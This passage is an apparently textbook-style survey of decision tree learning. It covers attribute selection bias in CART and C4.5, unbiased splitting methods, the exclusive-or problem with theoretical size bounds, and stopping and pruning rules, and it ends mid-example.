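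Even among tests that pass the average-gain rule, the gain ratio favours uneven splits. Harris compares two tests on 50 cases, 30 from one class and 20 from the other. Both tests separate the same ten cases, all from one class. The first leaves the remaining 40 cases together, while the second divides them into ten groups of four, each with the same mix of classes. Both gain 0.322 bits, but the gain ratio is 0.446 for the first test and 0.095 for the second. Preferring the first test seems right here, since the ten small groups provide no extra information about the class. However, one of its branches ends at once, while the other still holds most of the cases and may need many more tests. Harris concludes that the gain ratio is more likely than information gain to produce lopsided trees, with some leaves close to the root and others far from it.

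### Small groups look purer than they are

A useless attribute can score well for two reasons, which affect CART and C4.5 differently. One is that impurity measured on a few cases is, on average, too low. As a result, an attribute with random values will show an apparent gain unless every group has exactly the same class proportions as the node, as Quinlan pointed out in 1986.

Strobl (2005), in *Statistical Sources of Variable Selection Bias in Classification Tree Algorithms*, worked out the size of this effect for Gini impurity with two classes. Let *p* be the true proportion of the first class, so the true impurity is G = 2p(1 − p). The algorithm estimates *p* from the cases in each group. A group of one case always has an estimated impurity of zero. When *p* = 0.5, a group of two cases is pure half the time and evenly split half the time, so its estimated impurity averages 0.25, although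 the true value is 0.5. In general, the estimate from a group of *m* cases averages G − G/m.

Now suppose that a useless attribute divides *n* cases into groups of n₁ and n₂. The true gain is zero, because both groups come from the same mixture of classes. The expected value of the gain that the program calculates is:

```
expected gain = (G - G/n) - [ (n1/n)(G - G/n1) + (n2/n)(G - G/n2) ]
              = (G - G/n) - [ G - 2G/n ]
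              = G/n
```

The group sizes cancel out, so the expected gain doesn't depend on how evenly the test divides the cases. Each additional branch increases the expected gain by G/n, so a useless attribute with *k* branches has an expected gain of (k − 1)G/n.

With 100 cases from two equally common classes, G is 0.5. A useless attribute then gains 0.005 on average with two branches and 0.045 with ten. A split into two equal groups would also gain 0.045 if 65% of one group and 35% of the other belonged to the first class, which most people would take for a real pattern. With 100 branches, one for each case, the expected gain is 0.495, which is all of the expected impurity at the node. The expected gain rises with each added branch, so a useless attribute with three values already has an advantage over one with two, and the case number has the largest advantage.

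Strobl gives the derivation only for the Gini measure, but notes that the same mechanisms apply to information gain. Quinlan encountered a version of this problem when deciding how ID3 should treat missing values. In his example, splitting on a useless attribute left the full one bit of uncertainty about the class. Deleting the value for one case and treating "unknown" as a third category reduced this to 0.84 bits, so the missing value made the attribute seem more useful. Quinlan instead spread such cases over the known values, which can only lower the gain.

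### More thresholds, more lucky splits

CART always makes two groups, so extra branches cannot inflate its scores. But the expected gain of G/n is for a test fixed in advance, whereas CART keeps the best of all the possible splits on an attribute. There is only one possible split for an attribute with two values, but there are 511 for an attribute with ten categories. The more splits a program tries, the higher the best score is likely to be by chance. Statisticians call this the problem of *multiple comparisons*.

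The weather data show this too, if the program treats the case number as numeric. The first two mornings both belong to class N, so the test "case number at most 2" separates a pure group of two from a group of nine P and three N. Its Gini gain is 0.138. The best split on a real attribute, whether the outlook is overcast, gains 0.102, so CART would put the case number at the root. A version of C4.5 from before 1996 would have done the same, because the test gains 0.245 bits and has a gain ratio of 0.414, far above outlook's 0.156. The test also satisfies the rule about two cases per branch.

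This could plausibly happen by chance. If the mornings were in random order, the chance that the first two both belonged to class N would be 11%. A threshold just before the last two mornings would work equally well, so the chance of a pure pair of N at one end or the other is about 21%. The other 11 thresholds increase the risk further, though to less than 13 times that of a single threshold, because neighbouring thresholds divide the cases in almost the same way.

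Missing values affect the two causes in opposite directions. If a program scores each attribute only on the cases whose value it has, an attribute with many missing values offers fewer thresholds, which should make it less likely to be chosen. But its smaller *n* raises its expected gain, G/n, and makes its score vary more. Kim and Loh (2001), in *Classification trees with unbiased multiway splits*, found that two-way splits favoured numeric attributes with more missing values. Strobl found the same in a simulation with ten useless attributes, where the Gini criterion selected one of them more often as more of its values were deleted. The smaller sample evidently has a larger effect than the reduced number of thresholds. An attribute could therefore appear near the top of a tree partly because many of its values are missing.

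### Measuring the bias

Researchers usually measure selection bias by generating several attributes that are unrelated to the class and differ in only one respect, such as their number of values. An unbiased criterion would choose each equally often. Kim and Loh used this design for two-way splits and found that the Gini criterion favoured categorical attributes with more categories. Since two-way splits always have the same number of branches, Strobl attributes this result entirely to multiple comparisons.

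*Bias in Information-Based Measures in Decision Tree Induction* (White and Liu, 1994) tested information gain, gain ratio and a newer measure by Ramon López de Mántaras in simulations. All three favoured attributes with many values, even though Quinlan had introduced the gain ratio to solve this problem. White and Liu recommended measures based on the chi-squared distribution instead. These compare the class counts in each group with the counts expected if the attribute and the class were unrelated, and they allow for the larger differences that attributes with more values show by chance.

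*On Biases in Estimating Multi-Valued Attributes* (Kononenko, 1995) compared eleven measures, treating informative and irrelevant attributes separately. The scores of information gain, the Gini measure and two others tended to rise linearly with the number of values, as one would expect from Strobl's (k − 1)G/n. The gain ratio's score rose with the number of values for irrelevant attributes but fell for informative ones. It therefore corrects too little when an attribute is irrelevant and makes an unwelcome correction when it is informative.

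Kononenko also thought less of chi-squared tests than White and Liu did, because he found that they could not distinguish between attributes of different quality. The researchers may have disagreed partly because they evaluated the tests differently. A test can treat all useless attributes equally and still rank useful ones poorly, for instance because all their p-values are practically zero. (A *p-value* is the probability of a score at least as good as the observed one if the attribute has no relation to the class.) Kononenko proposed a measure based on description length, whose score falls only slightly as the number of values grows.

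In *Classification and Regression Tree Construction*, Dobra (2002), drawing on work with Johannes Gehrke, measured the bias as the base-10 logarithm of the odds that a criterion chooses one useless attribute over another. Zero means no bias, and one means odds of ten to one. When one attribute had ten values and the other had two, information gain was very strongly biased towards the one with ten unless one of the classes was extremely rare. Gini gain and gain ratio had a smaller bias in the same direction, and the p-value of a chi-squared test had almost none.

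### Quinlan's charge for thresholds

Researchers reported that C4.5 did relatively badly on data with many numeric attributes. Quinlan concluded that, because C4.5 can choose the threshold for a numeric attribute, that attribute has an advantage over categorical attributes and over numeric attributes with fewer distinct values. In 1996, he changed C4.5 to deal with this advantage.

His correction comes from the *minimum description length* principle, by which the best theory is the one that allows the shortest complete description of the data. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both know the attribute values of every training case, but only the sender knows the classes. The sender transmits a tree, followed by corrections for the cases it gets wrong. A split that gains information shortens the corrections, but the sender also has to describe the split. If a numeric attribute has *N* distinct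 values at the node, naming one of its N − 1 thresholds takes log₂(N − 1) bits. A split on a categorical attribute has no threshold to name. Gain is measured per case, so Quinlan divides this cost by |D|, the number of cases at the node, and subtracts it:

```
adjusted gain = information gain - log2(N - 1) / |D|
```

The penalty is only 0.010 bits for 1,000 cases that all have different values, but 0.317 bits for ten such cases, so it has its greatest effect far down the tree, where the nodes are small. In the weather data, the penalty for the case number, treated as a numeric attribute, is 0.264 bits, which is more than the 0.245 bits that its best threshold gains. The adjusted gain is therefore negative, and the revised program excludes the case number.

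The program now chooses the threshold for each attribute by information gain, then compares the attributes by gain ratio, using the adjusted gain. Quinlan tested the old and new versions on 20 data sets, with ten rounds of ten-fold cross-validation on each. In each round, the program builds ten trees, training each on nine tenths of the data and testing it on the remaining tenth. On average, the new version's error was 4% lower in relative terms, and its pruned trees were 12% smaller.

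He then added 20 irrelevant attributes to every data set, ten containing random numbers and ten categorical with ten random values. This raised the old version's error by an average of 12%. On the enlarged data, the new version's error was 10% lower than the old one's and its trees were 34% smaller.

| Data set | Error, old | Error, new | Tree size, old | Tree size, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 28.3% | 25.4% | 128.2 | 44.0 |
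| Horse colic | 15.1% | 15.0% | 20.0 | 9.7 |
| Horse colic, irrelevant attributes added | 20.1% | 15.1% | 39.9 | 8.9 |
| Labour contracts | 16.7% | 19.1% | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Waveforms, irrelevant attributes added | 28.0% | 30.1% | 48.9 | 27.9 |

The results are clearest for the horse colic data, where random attributes doubled the size of the old version's trees and made them a third less accurate, but had practically no effect on the new version. The new version did worse on the labour and waveform sets, which have only 57 and 300 cases. The penalty per case is larger in small data sets, so it may have excluded useful thresholds as well.

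Quinlan also tested the parts of the change separately. Choosing thresholds by gain instead of gain ratio made almost no difference on average. Excluding attributes whose gain did not exceed the penalty accounted for most of the reduction in tree size and about half of the reduction in error. Using the adjusted gain to rank the remaining attributes accounted for the rest, and it helped even when all the attributes were numeric, because some numeric attributes have more distinct values than others.

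The penalty doesn't apply to categorical attributes, so a postcode attribute with hundreds of categories keeps its advantage. Quinlan noted that the argument should also extend to a C4.5 option that groups categories into subsets, where the program also searches many possible splits.

### Choosing the attribute before the threshold

CART and C4.5 choose an attribute and its split together. A more general remedy is to choose the attribute first, using a statistical test of how strongly each attribute is related to the class, and only then search for the best threshold or grouping on it. An attribute with many possible splits gets no advantage from them, because the program chooses the attribute before trying any splits.

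Quinlan tried earlier versions of this idea in ID3. He first required a minimum gain, but a minimum high enough to exclude irrelevant attributes also excluded relevant ones. He had more success with a chi-squared test, excluding an attribute unless the test could reject its irrelevance with very high confidence, such as 99%. ID3 still ranked the remaining attributes by information gain, so the test removed some irrelevant attributes without correcting the ranking.

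Loh (2009), in *Improving the Precision of Classification Trees*, ranks the attributes by the test itself, using a technique from his earlier program GUIDE:

1. Divide the values of each numeric attribute into three or four intervals. Leave categorical attributes as they are.
2. Count the cases of each class in each interval or category, and calculate the chi-squared statistic.
3. Convert the statistics to a common scale, so that attributes with different numbers of categories are comparable.
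4. Choose the attribute with the highest value, and search for its best split by Gini impurity.

Loh's method uses the intervals only to choose the attribute, and the final threshold can be anywhere. Loh tested the method on 10,000 simulated data sets, each with 500 cases and six useless attributes that ranged from two-valued to continuous. It chose each attribute between 16.0% and 17.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for an unbiased method. When the full method split on a combination of two attributes, as it sometimes does, Loh credited half a selection to each.

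Conditional inference trees, which Torsten Hothorn, Kurt Hornik and Achim Zeileis introduced in 2006, use permutation tests, which measure how unusual the observed relation between an attribute and the class would be if the classes were shuffled among the cases. Dobra and Gehrke proved more generally that the p-value of any splitting criterion is virtually unbiased. One could therefore keep the Gini measure but rank attributes by the p-values of their Gini gains instead of the size of the gains.

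The p-value is hard to calculate. Dobra considers exact calculation reasonably efficient only for two classes and two attribute values. Simulating many random data sets at every node is slow, and the standard approximations can be inaccurate when some counts are small, as they often are far down a tree. For splits with one branch per category, Dobra and Gehrke found a close approximation that is quick to compute. For numeric attributes and two classes, *Unbiased split selection for classification trees based on the Gini Index* derives the exact distribution of the highest Gini gain over all thresholds, so the p-value accounts for the number of thresholds tried.

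Removing the bias has not made trees consistently more accurate. Loh compared ten methods on 46 data sets. Conditional inference trees had the highest average error, significantly higher than three versions of Loh's own method and one other program that chooses attributes by testing. The average errors of C4.5 and rpart, which implements CART, did not differ significantly from those of any other method. Loh explains that good splits further down a tree can often make up for a poor one near the root. The predictions then stay accurate, but a reader can still misinterpret the poor split.

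Testing first can also make a tree too small. QUEST, a program that chooses attributes this way, made only one split on data about 412 women's experience of mammography, and its tree never predicted that a woman had had a mammogram within the past year. This is partly because QUEST tests attributes one at a time, so it misses those that matter only in combination, as greedy search does.

### Unbiased among useless attributes only

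The simulations that show these methods to be unbiased mostly use attributes unrelated to the class. In practice, people hope that at least some of their attributes are related to it. *Enhanced Survival Trees* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) examines both situations. Its trees predict the time until an event such as death, and they score splits by the logrank statistic, a standard measure of the difference in survival between two groups, instead of by impurity. They search for the best split as CART does, so the same bias arises.

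Each simulated data set had 200 cases and five attributes: one with two values, one with ten ordered values, one with 50, one continuous, and one with ten unordered categories. When no attribute affected survival, the greedy search chose attributes with more possible splits more often. It chose the one with ten unordered categories most often, because that attribute offers 511 splits, against at most 199 for the continuous one. GUIDE chose each attribute about 20% of the time, as an unbiased method should.

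Zhou and colleagues then gave all five attributes equally strong effects, each of which a single two-way split could capture. Greedy search still favoured the attributes with more values, but GUIDE now favoured the one with only two. This may be because GUIDE's test on a two-valued attribute compares exactly the two groups that differ, whereas its test on a continuous attribute spreads the same difference over four intervals, making it harder to detect. So a method that is unbiased among useless attributes can still be biased among useful ones.

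Their own alternative chooses the best split for each attribute on one resampled part of the data, then scores those splits on another part that only partly overlaps the first. A split that looked good by luck will usually score worse the second time. This method chose the five attributes about equally often, both when none had an effect and when all did. But when only the two-valued attribute had an effect, GUIDE was quickest to detect a weak effect, and greedy search chose the right attribute over 90% of the time once the effect was strong. The new method performed between the two.

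### Reading the top of a tree

An attribute may be near the root of a CART or C4.5 tree because it is closely related to the class, because it has many values, or, in some programs, because many of its values are missing. The printed tree looks the same in each case. People naturally take the attributes nearest the root to be the most important, but selection bias means that this needs checking. Loh points out that irrelevant attributes make a tree more cumbersome to interpret and can mislead the reader.

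The seriousness of this bias depends mainly on the number of cases per value. With 10,000 cases from two equally common classes, a useless ten-valued attribute split into one branch per value has an expected Gini gain of 0.00045, so it is unlikely to be chosen over an attribute noticeably related to the class. With 100 cases, the expected gain is 100 times as large. A tree built from a large data set may therefore have a reliable test at the root but useless tests further down, where only a few dozen cases remain.

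A reader with access to the data can check an attribute by repeatedly shuffling the classes among the cases, which destroys any real relation, and growing a new tree each time. If the attribute often reaches the root of these trees, or gains about as much there as it did in the original tree, its position in the original is weak evidence of relevance. Breiman's Colorado court tree would have been a good candidate for this check because the attribute behind the District N split had several categories.

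## Attribute interactions that one-step splitting misses

Selection bias can put a useless attribute at the top of a tree. An essential attribute can also end up far down the tree, or be missing from it, because it carries no information about the class until the tree has tested another attribute. In a mild case from the weather data, CART puts off the sunny-or-rainy question because its immediate gain is so small.

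### The exclusive-or problem

Suppose that A and B are attributes with the values 0 and 1, and that the class is "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. A staircase light with a switch on each floor works like this. The rule is called *exclusive or*, or the *parity* of two attributes, and a tree with four leaves represents it perfectly:

```
A?
 |-- 0 --> B?
 |          |-- 0 --> no
 |          |-- 1 --> yes
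 |-- 1 --> B?
            |-- 0 --> yes
            |-- 1 --> no
```

Suppose the root has 400 cases, 100 for each combination of A and B, of which 200 are "yes" and 200 are "no". A split on A produces two groups, each with 100 "yes" and 100 "no", so the Gini impurity is 0.5 before and after. The same is true of B. Strict concavity doesn't guarantee a decrease here, because the groups have the same class proportions as the root. But once the tree has split on A, splitting on B makes every group pure.

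Quinlan describes a stopping rule under which C4.5 makes a node a leaf if every possible test has zero gain. Here, the rule produces a tree with one leaf, which is wrong half the time. A reader would naturally conclude that neither A nor B is related to the class, even though together they determine it.

Suppose we add 98 irrelevant binary attributes, with all combinations of values equally common, and a program ignores this stopping rule and breaks ties at random. The program has a 2% chance of picking A or B at the root. If it picks one of the other 98, the same problem recurs in each branch, with 99 attributes left. After ten levels, only about 17% of cases have been tested on both A and B, so the error is still about 41%. Reducing it to 25% takes about 30 levels and more than 500 million leaves. The complete tree would have about 10^27 leaves on average.

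In *Boosting Theory Towards Practice*, Kearns used the parity of two attributes to show that CART and C4.5 have no general guarantee of finding a small tree, even when one exists and the data contain no errors.

### What sampling noise changes

Real samples are almost never perfectly balanced. In 1,000 randomly drawn cases, the four combinations of A and B would each occur about, but not exactly, 250 times, so A and B would have small positive gains. The 98 irrelevant attributes would too. C4.5's zero-gain rule would then not apply, and the program would keep splitting.

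This makes it no better at finding A and B. Each is unrelated to the class when taken alone, so its expected Gini gain is 0.0005, the same as for any useless attribute with two values. The best of the 100 attributes typically gains about 0.004 by luck. Sampling noise now determines which attribute is chosen, instead of the program picking one at random, but the chance that it is A or B is still about 2%.

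The program also runs out of cases, because after eight levels of roughly even splits a node holds about four of the original 1,000. By then, only about 15% of paths have tested A or B. If the program keeps splitting until every leaf is pure, the tree classifies its training cases correctly but does little better than guessing on new ones. In Quinlan's experiment with added random attributes, C4.5 split on useless attributes in much the same way, although the experiment did not involve exclusive or.

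### A guarantee when every node has a useful test

Greedy splitting does have a guarantee if some test is always at least slightly informative. Kearns and Mansour (1996), in *On the Boosting Ability of Top-Down Decision Tree Learning Algorithms*, assume that however the cases are weighted, at least one available test predicts the class with an error of at most 1/2 − γ, where γ is the *advantage* over guessing. They prove that the procedures behind CART and C4.5 are *boosting* algorithms, meaning that they turn many such weak predictors into an accurate one.

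The weighting matters because a test can beat guessing without separating the classes. If 70% of the cases at a leaf are "yes", a test that always predicts "yes" is right 70% of the time, but it sends every case the same way. Kearns and Mansour therefore reweight the cases at each leaf so that the two classes count equally. A test with an error of at most 1/2 − γ on the reweighted cases must produce two groups with noticeably different class proportions, and neither group can be very small. Such a split reduces the impurity by at least a certain amount, and adding up these reductions gives a limit on the number of splits needed.

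For the error to fall below ε, the following numbers of splits are enough, where c is a constant that can differ from line to line:

```
Gini impurity:                   (1/ε)^( c / (γ² ε² log(1/ε)) )
entropy:                         (1/ε)^( c log(1/ε) / γ² )
Kearns and Mansour's criterion:  (1/ε)^( c / γ² )
```

Their own criterion measures impurity as 2√(q(1 − q)), where q is the proportion of one class. None of the bounds depends on the number of attributes. If the advantage is fixed, a fixed number of splits is enough to reduce the error from 49% to 1%.

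The bounds grow at very different rates as ε shrinks. The table gives the base-2 logarithm of each, in multiples of c/γ². The constants differ between bounds, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Target error | Gini | Entropy | Kearns and Mansour's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 1/16 | 256 | 16 | 4 |
| 1/64 | 4,096 | 36 | 6 |

The reason is how each measure behaves at a nearly pure leaf, where q is small. Gini impurity, scaled to have a maximum of 1, is about 4q there, but the guaranteed reduction is only about 16γ²q², so the guaranteed fractional reduction shrinks in proportion to q. With entropy it shrinks much more slowly, and with Kearns and Mansour's criterion it doesn't shrink at all, because its curve bends so sharply near q = 0 and q = 1.

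These are upper limits, and Kearns and Mansour had no matching lower limits for Gini or entropy, so the limits don't show that CART's trees must be larger than C4.5's. They are also enormous. The proof for Kearns and Mansour's own criterion uses c = 32, which allows 10^3,200 splits when the advantage is 0.1 and the target error is 10%. Kearns reports that in experiments this criterion gave small but statistically significant improvements over C4.5 in accuracy and tree size.

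Kearns describes another case where the bounds were a poor guide to practice. AdaBoost, which combines many simple predictors by a weighted vote, needs only (1/(2γ²)) ln(1/ε) rounds, which suggests that it should be far better than C4.5, but the two performed fairly similarly in experiments. Kearns's explanation is that the advantage γ varies with the cases an algorithm is concentrating on, and C4.5 tended to have larger advantages on its cases than AdaBoost had on its own.

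### What the assumption excludes

Exclusive or violates the assumption. When the four combinations of A and B are equally common, a test on any one attribute has an error of exactly 1/2, so γ is zero and the bounds are infinite. More generally, the assumption holds for all weightings of the examples only if a weighted vote of the available tests can represent the class, and no weighted vote of tests on A and B can represent exclusive or.

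The assumption can also hold with an advantage too small to be useful. Suppose the class is the majority value of *n* binary attributes. Some attribute always has an advantage of about 1/n, but any tree with an error below 25% needs a number of leaves exponential in *n*. A better search would not help, because no small tree can represent this class to that accuracy.

Kearns and Mansour need the assumption to hold only for the reweighted cases at the nodes of the tree, not for every weighting. But they add that this weaker condition holds if and only if the method performs well, so it is hard to check in advance. In practice, one would discover that the advantage had vanished by seeing the tree stop improving.

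### Influence and monotone targets

Blanc, Lange and Tan (2019), in *Top-down induction of decision trees*, asked how large a greedy tree can become compared with the smallest possible one. In their setting, a rule f, called the *target*, determines the class from *n* binary attributes, and all 2^n combinations of values are equally likely. The program uses exact proportions, so sampling noise does not affect the tree.

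They measure the importance of an attribute by its *influence*, the probability that changing its value changes the class:

```
Inf_i(f) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ f(x with attribute i flipped) ]
```

In the exclusive-or problem, A and B each have an influence of 1, the highest possible, and the irrelevant attributes have an influence of 0. A method that splits on the most influential attribute therefore finds the four-leaf tree immediately. A method that splits by impurity may, depending on how the program breaks ties, build a tree whose size is exponential in *n* before it does better than guessing.

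An attribute can have influence even if splitting on it doesn't reduce impurity, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, suppose changing A from 0 to 1 turns "no" into "yes" when B is 0, and "yes" into "no" when B is 1, leaving the overall proportion of "yes" the same.

This cancellation can't happen if the target is *monotone*, meaning that changing an attribute from 0 to 1 never turns a "yes" into a "no". In symbols, f(x) ≤ f(y) whenever every attribute of x is at most the corresponding attribute of y. A lender's rule would be monotone if a higher income or a longer credit history could only ever help an applicant. All the changes then go in the same direction, so the influence of an attribute is simply the difference it makes to the proportion of "yes":

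```
Inf_i(f) = Pr[yes | attribute i = 1] - Pr[yes | attribute i = 0]
```

When attributes divide the examples evenly, the gain from a split increases with the difference in class proportions between its two branches, under every impurity measure. For a monotone target, Gini impurity and entropy therefore both choose the most influential attribute at every node.

The results for the influence criterion on arbitrary targets do not apply to CART or C4.5. Blanc and colleagues proved that if a tree with *s* leaves represents the target exactly, splitting by influence reaches an error of ε with at most s^O(log(s/ε) log(1/ε)) leaves. (O means "at most a constant multiple of", and Ω below means "at least a constant multiple of".) No impurity method can have such a guarantee, because exclusive or has a tree with four leaves. But influence is hard to measure, because it requires the class of the same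 case with one attribute changed, and ordinary training data rarely contain such pairs. Even with this information, splitting by influence needs s^Ω(log s) leaves for some targets, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors in the exponent.

### Monotone targets can still produce large trees

Splitting on impurity finds the most influential attribute of a monotone target, but it doesn't always build a reasonably small tree. Blanc and colleagues disproved Amos Fiat and Dmitry Pechyony's 2004 conjecture that it does, as well as a weaker version that Homin Lee proposed in 2009, which allowed some error.

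Their simplest counterexample has several levels. Each level has four attributes, written as a string such as 0011, and a fifth attribute called y. The class is determined as follows:

- If the string is 0011, go on to the next level.
- If it can be made from 0011 by changing one or more 0s to 1s, the class is "yes".
- If it can be made from 0011 by changing one or more 1s to 0s, the class is "no".
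- Otherwise, the class is "yes" if y is 1 and "no" if y is 0.

After the last level, one further attribute decides the class.

For nine of the 16 possible strings, y determines the outcome. Its influence is therefore 9/16, the highest of any attribute, so an impurity-based method tests y first. This is a mistake, because y is irrelevant when the string is 0011. Both branches of the test on y must then identify that string, and each needs its own copy of the tree for all the remaining levels, so the number of copies doubles at every level.

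Working through the construction with *h* levels gives a greedy tree with 10 × 2^h − 8 leaves, whereas a tree that tests the string first has at most 24h + 2. With ten levels, that is 10,232 leaves against 242. With 20 levels and 101 attributes, it is about 10.5 million against 482.

Most of this growth concerns very few cases, since only one in 16 reaches the second level. A program that accepted a small error could stop early and avoid it. Blanc and colleagues therefore constructed harder targets, for which stopping early doesn't help. For any error ε below 1/2, some monotone targets with an *s*-leaf tree force every impurity method to build at least

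```
s^Ω( (log s)^(1/4) )
```

leaves, again leaving out smaller factors in the exponent. The exponent keeps growing with *s*, so the size eventually exceeds any fixed power of *s*. But it grows extremely slowly. For the fourth root of log₂ *s* to reach 4, the smallest tree would need 2^256 leaves. The theorem rules out a general guarantee of small trees, but it implies almost nothing about how much larger than necessary a typical CART tree is.

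### Upper bounds for monotone targets

There are also limits on how badly an impurity method can do. In *Provable guarantees for decision tree induction*, Blanc, Lange and Tan (2020) proved the bounds below for Gini impurity, entropy and any other sufficiently concave measure. Here, "monotone" allows the direction to differ between attributes, so a higher income might always favour "yes" and a higher debt always favour "no". Opt is the error of the best tree with *s* leaves.

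| Target | Distribution of the attributes | Error reached | Leaves needed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone, and exactly an *s*-leaf tree | binary, all combinations equally likely | ε | s^O(√(log s)/ε) |
| Any monotone target | binary, all combinations equally likely | opt + ε | s^O((log s)/ε²) |
| Any monotone target | numeric, independent of one another | opt + ε, for balanced trees only | s^O((log s)/ε²), with extra logarithmic factors |

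A *balanced* tree is one whose depth is at most a constant multiple of log *s*. All three bounds require the attributes to be independent of one another, but attributes in real data, such as income, age and credit history, are usually related. Blanc and colleagues list dependent attributes as an open problem.

The constants in these bounds are best for Gini impurity, then entropy, then Kearns and Mansour's criterion, which reverses the order in Kearns and Mansour's analysis. The newer bounds depend on how strongly each curve bends near the middle, where it is flattest, whereas the older ones depend on how it behaves near the ends. When attributes are binary, all their combinations are equally likely and the target is monotone, all the measures choose the same attribute at any given leaf, so the choice of measure affects only which leaf the program splits next. The order of splits makes no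 difference if the program grows the tree fully before pruning it.

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020) state in *Estimating decision tree learnability with polylogarithmic sample complexity* that the second bound requires a number of training cases roughly proportional to the size of the tree being built. This number depends on the number of attributes only through its logarithm, so irrelevant attributes add relatively little to the data required when the target is monotone, unlike in the exclusive-or problem.

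The second bound is close to the best possible. Blanc and colleagues describe a monotone target for which some tree with *s* leaves has an error of at most 1%, but every impurity method has an error of at least 49% even after growing s^Ω(log s) leaves, ignoring smaller factors in the exponent. A first set of attributes determines the class in nearly all cases, and a majority vote among a second set determines it in one case in 1,000. The first set is so large that each of its attributes has little influence, and the sizes of the two sets are chosen so that each voting attribute has more. Impurity methods therefore mostly test attributes that matter in 0.1% of cases.

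### Are real data like this?

The usual reply is that exclusive or is an artificial example. Blanc and colleagues write that real data sets do not have such adversarial structures and that results for monotone targets tend to be a good guide to practice, but they offer no measurements to support this.

A better argument for one-step splitting is that the gains are exactly zero only if the attributes are perfectly balanced. Suppose A is still 1 in half the cases, but B is 1 in 60% of them. The proportion of "yes" is then 40% when A is 1 and 60% when A is 0, so a split on A has a Gini gain of 0.02. With 1,000 cases, this is well above the 0.004 that the best of 98 irrelevant attributes typically gains by chance, so the program would nearly always split on A and then B. Alon Brutzkus, Amit Daniely and Eran Malach proved a general result of this kind for ID3. It covers targets that depend on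 only a few attributes, when the proportions of 0s and 1s are slightly perturbed at random.

However, this argument depends on having enough data. With 100 cases, the irrelevant attribute with the highest gain typically reaches about 0.036 by chance and would usually be chosen over A. The lower nodes of a tree built from a large data set also have few cases, so interactions are hardest to detect there, even if none of them is an exact exclusive or.

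The counterexamples with monotone targets don't rely on exact cancellation, so Blanc and colleagues consider them more robust, though still only theoretical, evidence of the weaknesses of CART and C4.5. These counterexamples are also carefully constructed, and no theorem can establish how often similar cases occur in medical or financial data.

### Looking further ahead

A program can detect exclusive-or if it scores pairs of successive tests instead of single ones. This is the *lookahead* that Quinlan dropped when he developed ID3. With 100 binary attributes, greedy search scores 100 tests at the root. Looking one level further requires scoring 99 second tests in each of the two branches of every first test, or 19,800 in all. A third level raises the number to about 3.9 million. Each extra level allows the program to detect parities of one more attribute. Two-level lookahead would find A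 and B, but every pair of tests would have zero gain if the class depended on the parity of three attributes.

Another option is to allow richer tests, such as "A and B differ", which solves the exclusive-or problem in a single split. Kearns and Mansour point out that more powerful tests may reduce the error in fewer splits, but finding the best one takes longer. With 100 attributes, for example, there are 4,950 pairs to search. Trying more candidates also worsens the problem of multiple comparisons, and a test on two attributes is harder to read than a test on one.

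Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion*, keep tests on single attributes but change how the program scores them. They code the class and the attributes as −1 and +1. When all combinations are equally likely, ranking attributes by impurity is the same as ranking them by E[f(x) x_i]², the squared correlation between the class and attribute *i*. The new score adds the correlations between the class and products of several attributes, for every set S that contains *i* and has at most *d* members:

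```
score(i) = sum over S of  (1 - δ)^|S| × E[ f(x) × product of x_j for j in S ]²
```

The factor (1 − δ)^|S|, with δ between 0 and 1, gives larger sets less weight. In the exclusive-or problem, A and B are each uncorrelated with the class, but their product matches it apart from the sign. A and B therefore each score (1 − δ)², while the 98 irrelevant attributes score zero. The program picks A or B at the root, and the finished tree still consists of ordinary tests that a person can follow.

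With this criterion, Blanc and colleagues obtained a guarantee for every target, monotone or not, provided that all combinations of attribute values are equally likely. A tree with s^O((log s)²/ε²) leaves, ignoring smaller factors in the exponent, has an error of at most a constant multiple of opt, plus ε. This guarantee is weaker than the one for monotone targets because of the constant multiple: if the best small tree has an error of 10%, a multiple of five would allow an error of 50%.

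The higher-order criterion also requires much more computation. Estimating a score takes n^O(d) steps, and the guarantee uses *d* = log(1/ε)/δ, where δ is ε/log *s*. For a four-leaf target and an ε of 0.1, this means considering sets of dozens of attributes, although pairs would be enough for exclusive or. Some extra computation is probably unavoidable. Kearns cites a 1994 proof that no method based only on estimating conditional probabilities can efficiently learn all small decision trees. CART and C4.5 are methods of this kind, and the higher-order criterion also relies on such estimates.

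## How stopping rules and pruning set the size of the tree

A tree-building program must determine how many splits to make as well as which ones. CART and C4.5 both grow a tree that is too large and then cut it back, which is called *pruning*. They choose what to cut by estimating errors on new cases. The size of the finished tree therefore depends on what seems to predict well, and the tree may still be too large for people to read.

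### Why pure leaves fit noise

Suppose that 25% of borrowers default and that no recorded attribute is related to default. The best tree is a single leaf that predicts "repaid", which is wrong 25% of the time. A tree with pure leaves must put every defaulter in the training data into a leaf labelled "defaulted". About a quarter of new borrowers will fall into those leaves, and 75% of them will repay. Of the other three quarters, 25% will default. The error rate is therefore about 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25, or 37.5%, so the extra leaves make the predictions worse.

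*A Further Study of Pruning Methods in Decision Tree Induction*, by Esposito, Malerba and Semeraro, describes a more extreme example, in which 1,024 cases have 20 random two-valued attributes and are randomly assigned to two equally likely classes. A tree with 990 leaves could classify all the training cases correctly and still have no predictive power. Real data can come close to this. Their larger study, *A Comparative Analysis of Methods for Pruning Decision Trees* (1997), found three medical data sets on which unpruned C4.5 trees made more errors on new cases than always predicting the most common class.

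### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop splitting sooner. These are the usual rules for making a node a leaf:

- Its cases all share a class, or all have the same attribute values, so that no test can separate them.
- The node, or one of the groups that a split would produce, has fewer than a minimum number of cases.
- No split reaches a minimum gain.
- A chi-squared test finds no significant relation between any attribute and the class.
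- The node is already at the maximum depth.

The first rule is harmless, but the others can stop a tree too soon. A minimum number of cases prevents the tree from forming leaves for real but rare exceptions. A chi-squared test has much the same effect, because small groups seldom give significant results. According to Rokach and Maimon's *Decision Trees* (2005), strict rules tend to produce small trees that miss real patterns, while loose rules tend to produce large trees that fit noise.

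A minimum gain has a further problem, which an invented tree for 200 borrowers shows. The brackets give the numbers who repaid and defaulted.

```
A (90, 110)
 |-- B (60, 40)
 |    |-- D (32, 18)
 |    |    |-- leaf (30, 2)
 |    |    |-- leaf (2, 16)
 |    |-- E (28, 22)
 |         |-- leaf (26, 2)
 |         |-- leaf (2, 20)
 |-- C (30, 70)
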